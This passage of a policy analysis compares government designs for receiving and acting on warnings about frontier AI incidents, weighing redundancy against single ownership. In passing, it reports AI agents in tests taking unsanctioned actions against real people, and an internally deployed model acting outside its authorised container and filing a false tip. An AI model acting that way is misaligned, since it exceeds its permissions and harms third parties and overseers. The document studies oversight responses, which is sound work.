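The table compares the designs as their proposers or the law describe them, without the improvements suggested in earlier sections. The lead agency is the FRONTIER Act's version, and the council and preparedness office follow their American models.

| Design | Who must receive the warning? | Who must decide, and by when? | What can it order? | What follows if it does nothing? | Would it survive a new president or a budget cut? |
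|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House task force | Weak: no law names anyone | Fair: known officials, but no deadline | Weak: only what its members' agencies can order | Weak: up to the president | Weak: a successor can end it |
| Lead agency | Strong: one under secretary | Weak: must review, need not decide | Strong, but only in a near-catastrophe | Weak: courts can rarely step in | Fair: secure in law, exposed on budget |
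| Stability council | Fair: members share what they choose | Weak: a vote, then up to 90 days | Weak: mostly recommendations | Weak: criticism in Congress | Fair: lasts, but may go quiet |
| Preparedness office | Weak: agencies may withhold information | Weak: alerts a president who has no deadline | None to speak of | Weak: an awkward hearing | Weak: can exist without staff |
| State and European laws | Fair: named offices, but mostly for actual harm | Weak: no deadline for frontier models | Strong in Europe, none in the states | Weak: penalties fall only on developers | Fair: open to preemption and delay |
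| One national recipient | Strong: one office, one form | Weak: agencies may pass reports around | Weak: must refer cases elsewhere | Fair: Congress may hear of the worst cases | Fair: officials can postpone the rules |
| Public register | Fair: a named addressee, once someone submits a warning | Fair: a public date, but no legal duty | None | Strong: anyone can see the silence | Fair: old entries survive, new ones may stop |

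No design rates better than "fair" on specifying who must decide and by when. The drafters have focused mostly on getting information to the government and, in some cases, giving officials emergency powers. The European seven-day rule for high-risk systems comes closest to a strong answer in current law, but it is still on hold.

The importance of each column depends on the incident, so the table is not a score. For example, a register would help little while an agent was moving through someone's servers, and an emergency shutdown power would have been excessive for a message in a spam folder.

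### What the precedents share

In nearly all of the financial and pandemic cases, somebody recognised at least part of the danger before most of the harm occurred. The cases differ in what the body responsible for responding lacked.

Some bodies did not have the warning, including disease control officials in Beijing early in the Wuhan outbreak and the SEC when hedge funds sold government bonds in March 2020. Philadelphia was similar, except that the company at the source did not know either. Better monitoring and faster reporting would help in these cases, but an emergency power would not, because officials cannot use it on a threat they don't know about.

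Other institutions had a warning but lacked the power to act on it. This was true of the Bank of England before 2008 and the White House pandemic office when bird flu reached dairy cows. WHO declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make governments respond. More reports would have changed little in any of these cases.

The hardest cases are the bodies that had both, such as the Federal Reserve before 2008 and again with Silicon Valley Bank, or the regulators of savings institutions in the 1980s. Officials waited because they hoped the problem would go away, wanted more evidence or did not want to upset an industry that their superiors favoured.

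The boundaries between these groups are not always clear. Brooksley Born's agency had some power over derivatives until Congress took part of it away, and FINRA's predecessor doubted its jurisdiction over Allen Stanford. These cases suggest that a body's power depends partly on what its rivals and its own lawyers will tolerate.

For bodies that had both a warning and the power to act, the most promising remedies make waiting difficult. The bank triggers and the 90-day replies to the transport safety board have mixed records, but both are better than leaving the response to an official's discretion.

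### Landau's case for redundancy

All of this assumes that a warning should have one owner. The American political scientist Martin Landau published the classic argument against this in 1969, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Reformers of public administration wanted to give each task to one agency and abolish any duplicates as waste. Landau replied that without duplication, the failure of one part can bring down the whole system. Engineers had learned to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by including spares, and he thought government could do the same. He saw the American constitution, with its two chambers of Congress and its overlapping state and federal powers, as an example.

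Suppose an office misses one serious warning in five. If two such offices receive every warning and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same serious warning only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). With three offices the figure is 0.8%, which a single excellent office would struggle to match.

Landau knew that this works only if the parts fail independently, which government offices often do not. Suppose each office still misses 20% of warnings, but half of those misses happen because the White House has told every office to ignore the subject. The chance that all the offices miss a warning is then 20% with one office, about 11% with two and about 10% with three. Creating more offices cannot lower it below 10%, because the instruction applies to all of them.

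In the United States, NIST, the NSA, CISA and the White House task force can all receive reports of AI incidents, but all answer to the same president. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at CAISSI, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been getting requests to report informally to a White House office. Such contact may be harmless and could even speed up a response. But if CAISSI were the sole owner of AI warnings, an official who wanted to suppress one would need to pressure only one organisation.

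A sole owner might also have to judge its own accidents. A British government institute that tests AI models gave agents internet access for a set of 122 cybersecurity challenges. In ten of the runs, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to KRDO. The institute said there was no evidence of real-world harm. An American evaluation centre could easily have a similar accident, and it should not be the only body that decides how serious it was.

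The mortgage crisis illustrates the risk of removing backup regulation. In the early 2000s several states passed laws against predatory lending. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, exempted those banks from most such laws. Borrowers therefore depended more on federal regulators, and the Fed did not adopt broad mortgage rules until July 2008. This is a good reason to be wary of overriding California's and New York's reporting laws before a federal system works.

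### Several recipients and one answer

Duplication adds salaries and may also make each office less careful. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies accidents with nuclear weapons, argued in 2004 that people guard less carefully when they know that others are guarding too. In the example above, if adding a second office relaxed both so much that each missed half of all warnings, both would miss the same warning 25% of the time, which is more often than one office working alone would miss it. FSOC's members may have relaxed in this way over Silicon Valley Bank.

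The best reply to Landau is that his argument applies much better to noticing a danger than to deciding what to do about it. Five agencies can read the same report without getting in each other's way, and one may see something the others missed. If all five can decide whether a developer may restart a test, the developer may receive contradictory orders and may follow the most convenient one. So a law can require that each warning go to several bodies and still make one official responsible for it.

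Congress is a rough example of a useful second recipient. On 10 August Rep. Greg Casar sent Anthropic questions about its earlier incidents. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that the company had not released its logs or said how often, in the past year, an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. The false tip was then about six weeks old and still undiscovered. A thorough search to answer the question might have found it, although Anthropic could have decided that a model with permission to browse the web was not outside its container. Unlike an inspector with a legal right to the logs, Casar had no power to insist.

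Requiring one official to respond still leaves a single point of failure, so the law needs a backup. If that official does not respond to a serious warning within, say, 72 hours, the case could pass automatically to a second official in a different department, with a copy to Congress. This provides redundancy in Landau's sense while keeping only one person responsible at a time.

A clear owner would not help if it answered promptly but wrongly, as Born's opponents did. The only real protection against a confident mistake is for other bodies to keep some powers, as California's attorney general does under general consumer law and the European Commission does over models on sale in Europe. Companies will find this annoying and sometimes expensive. That burden seems justified for warnings about the most serious dangers, but not for every web form sent to the wrong place.

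### Which designs fit together

A single national recipient and a lead agency are the most natural pair, because one collects warnings and the other can order a response. One office could even do both, but developers might then report less candidly. A version of aviation's solution would also work here, with developers sending minor near-misses to NIST and reporting control incidents to the agency with the power to act.

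A preparedness office would fit easily beside them if it wrote plans for using the lead agency's powers without claiming to direct them. A council would also fit if its main job was to compare evidence and give each serious warning to a named member. State and European offices could serve as independent backups, and a common form would keep the extra work small. A register could publish the most serious cases once it was safe, and its staff would need no power over the other bodies.

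The White House task force and a statutory lead agency would clash the most, since each could claim the final decision. A company in trouble would call whichever it expected to be more sympathetic. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would settle who decides in imminent catastrophes, but the two could still give conflicting instructions about smaller incidents. The task force could avoid this by running the reporting channel until Congress creates a permanent one, then handing over its records and contacts.

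An industry standards body could draw reports away from a national recipient, because its members might tell one another about an incident and feel that they had done their duty without telling the government. The remedy is to make clear that a report to the industry body does not replace one to the government. The designs would also compete for staff. CAISSI, a council, a preparedness office and the state offices would all want the same few people who can judge an odd test result, and the AI companies can usually pay them more. One strong technical team that the other bodies can consult would be better than five weak ones, even if it meant less redundancy.

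By a rough calculation, a combination of the designs could have brought an official decision before the 19 visa applications in August. Suppose a developer had to search its agents' records every week, report a serious finding within 24 hours and get an answer from the owner within 72 hours. Anthropic would have found the false tip by 25 July and reported it by 26 July, and an official would have decided by 29 July whether tests on live government websites could continue. If the search had caught the application in May, the decision would have come by early or mid-June, and there might have been no false tip. The earlier decision in this example depends mostly on the weekly search, which would also be the part most likely to fail, as Anthropic's own scan did when it missed the January break-in.
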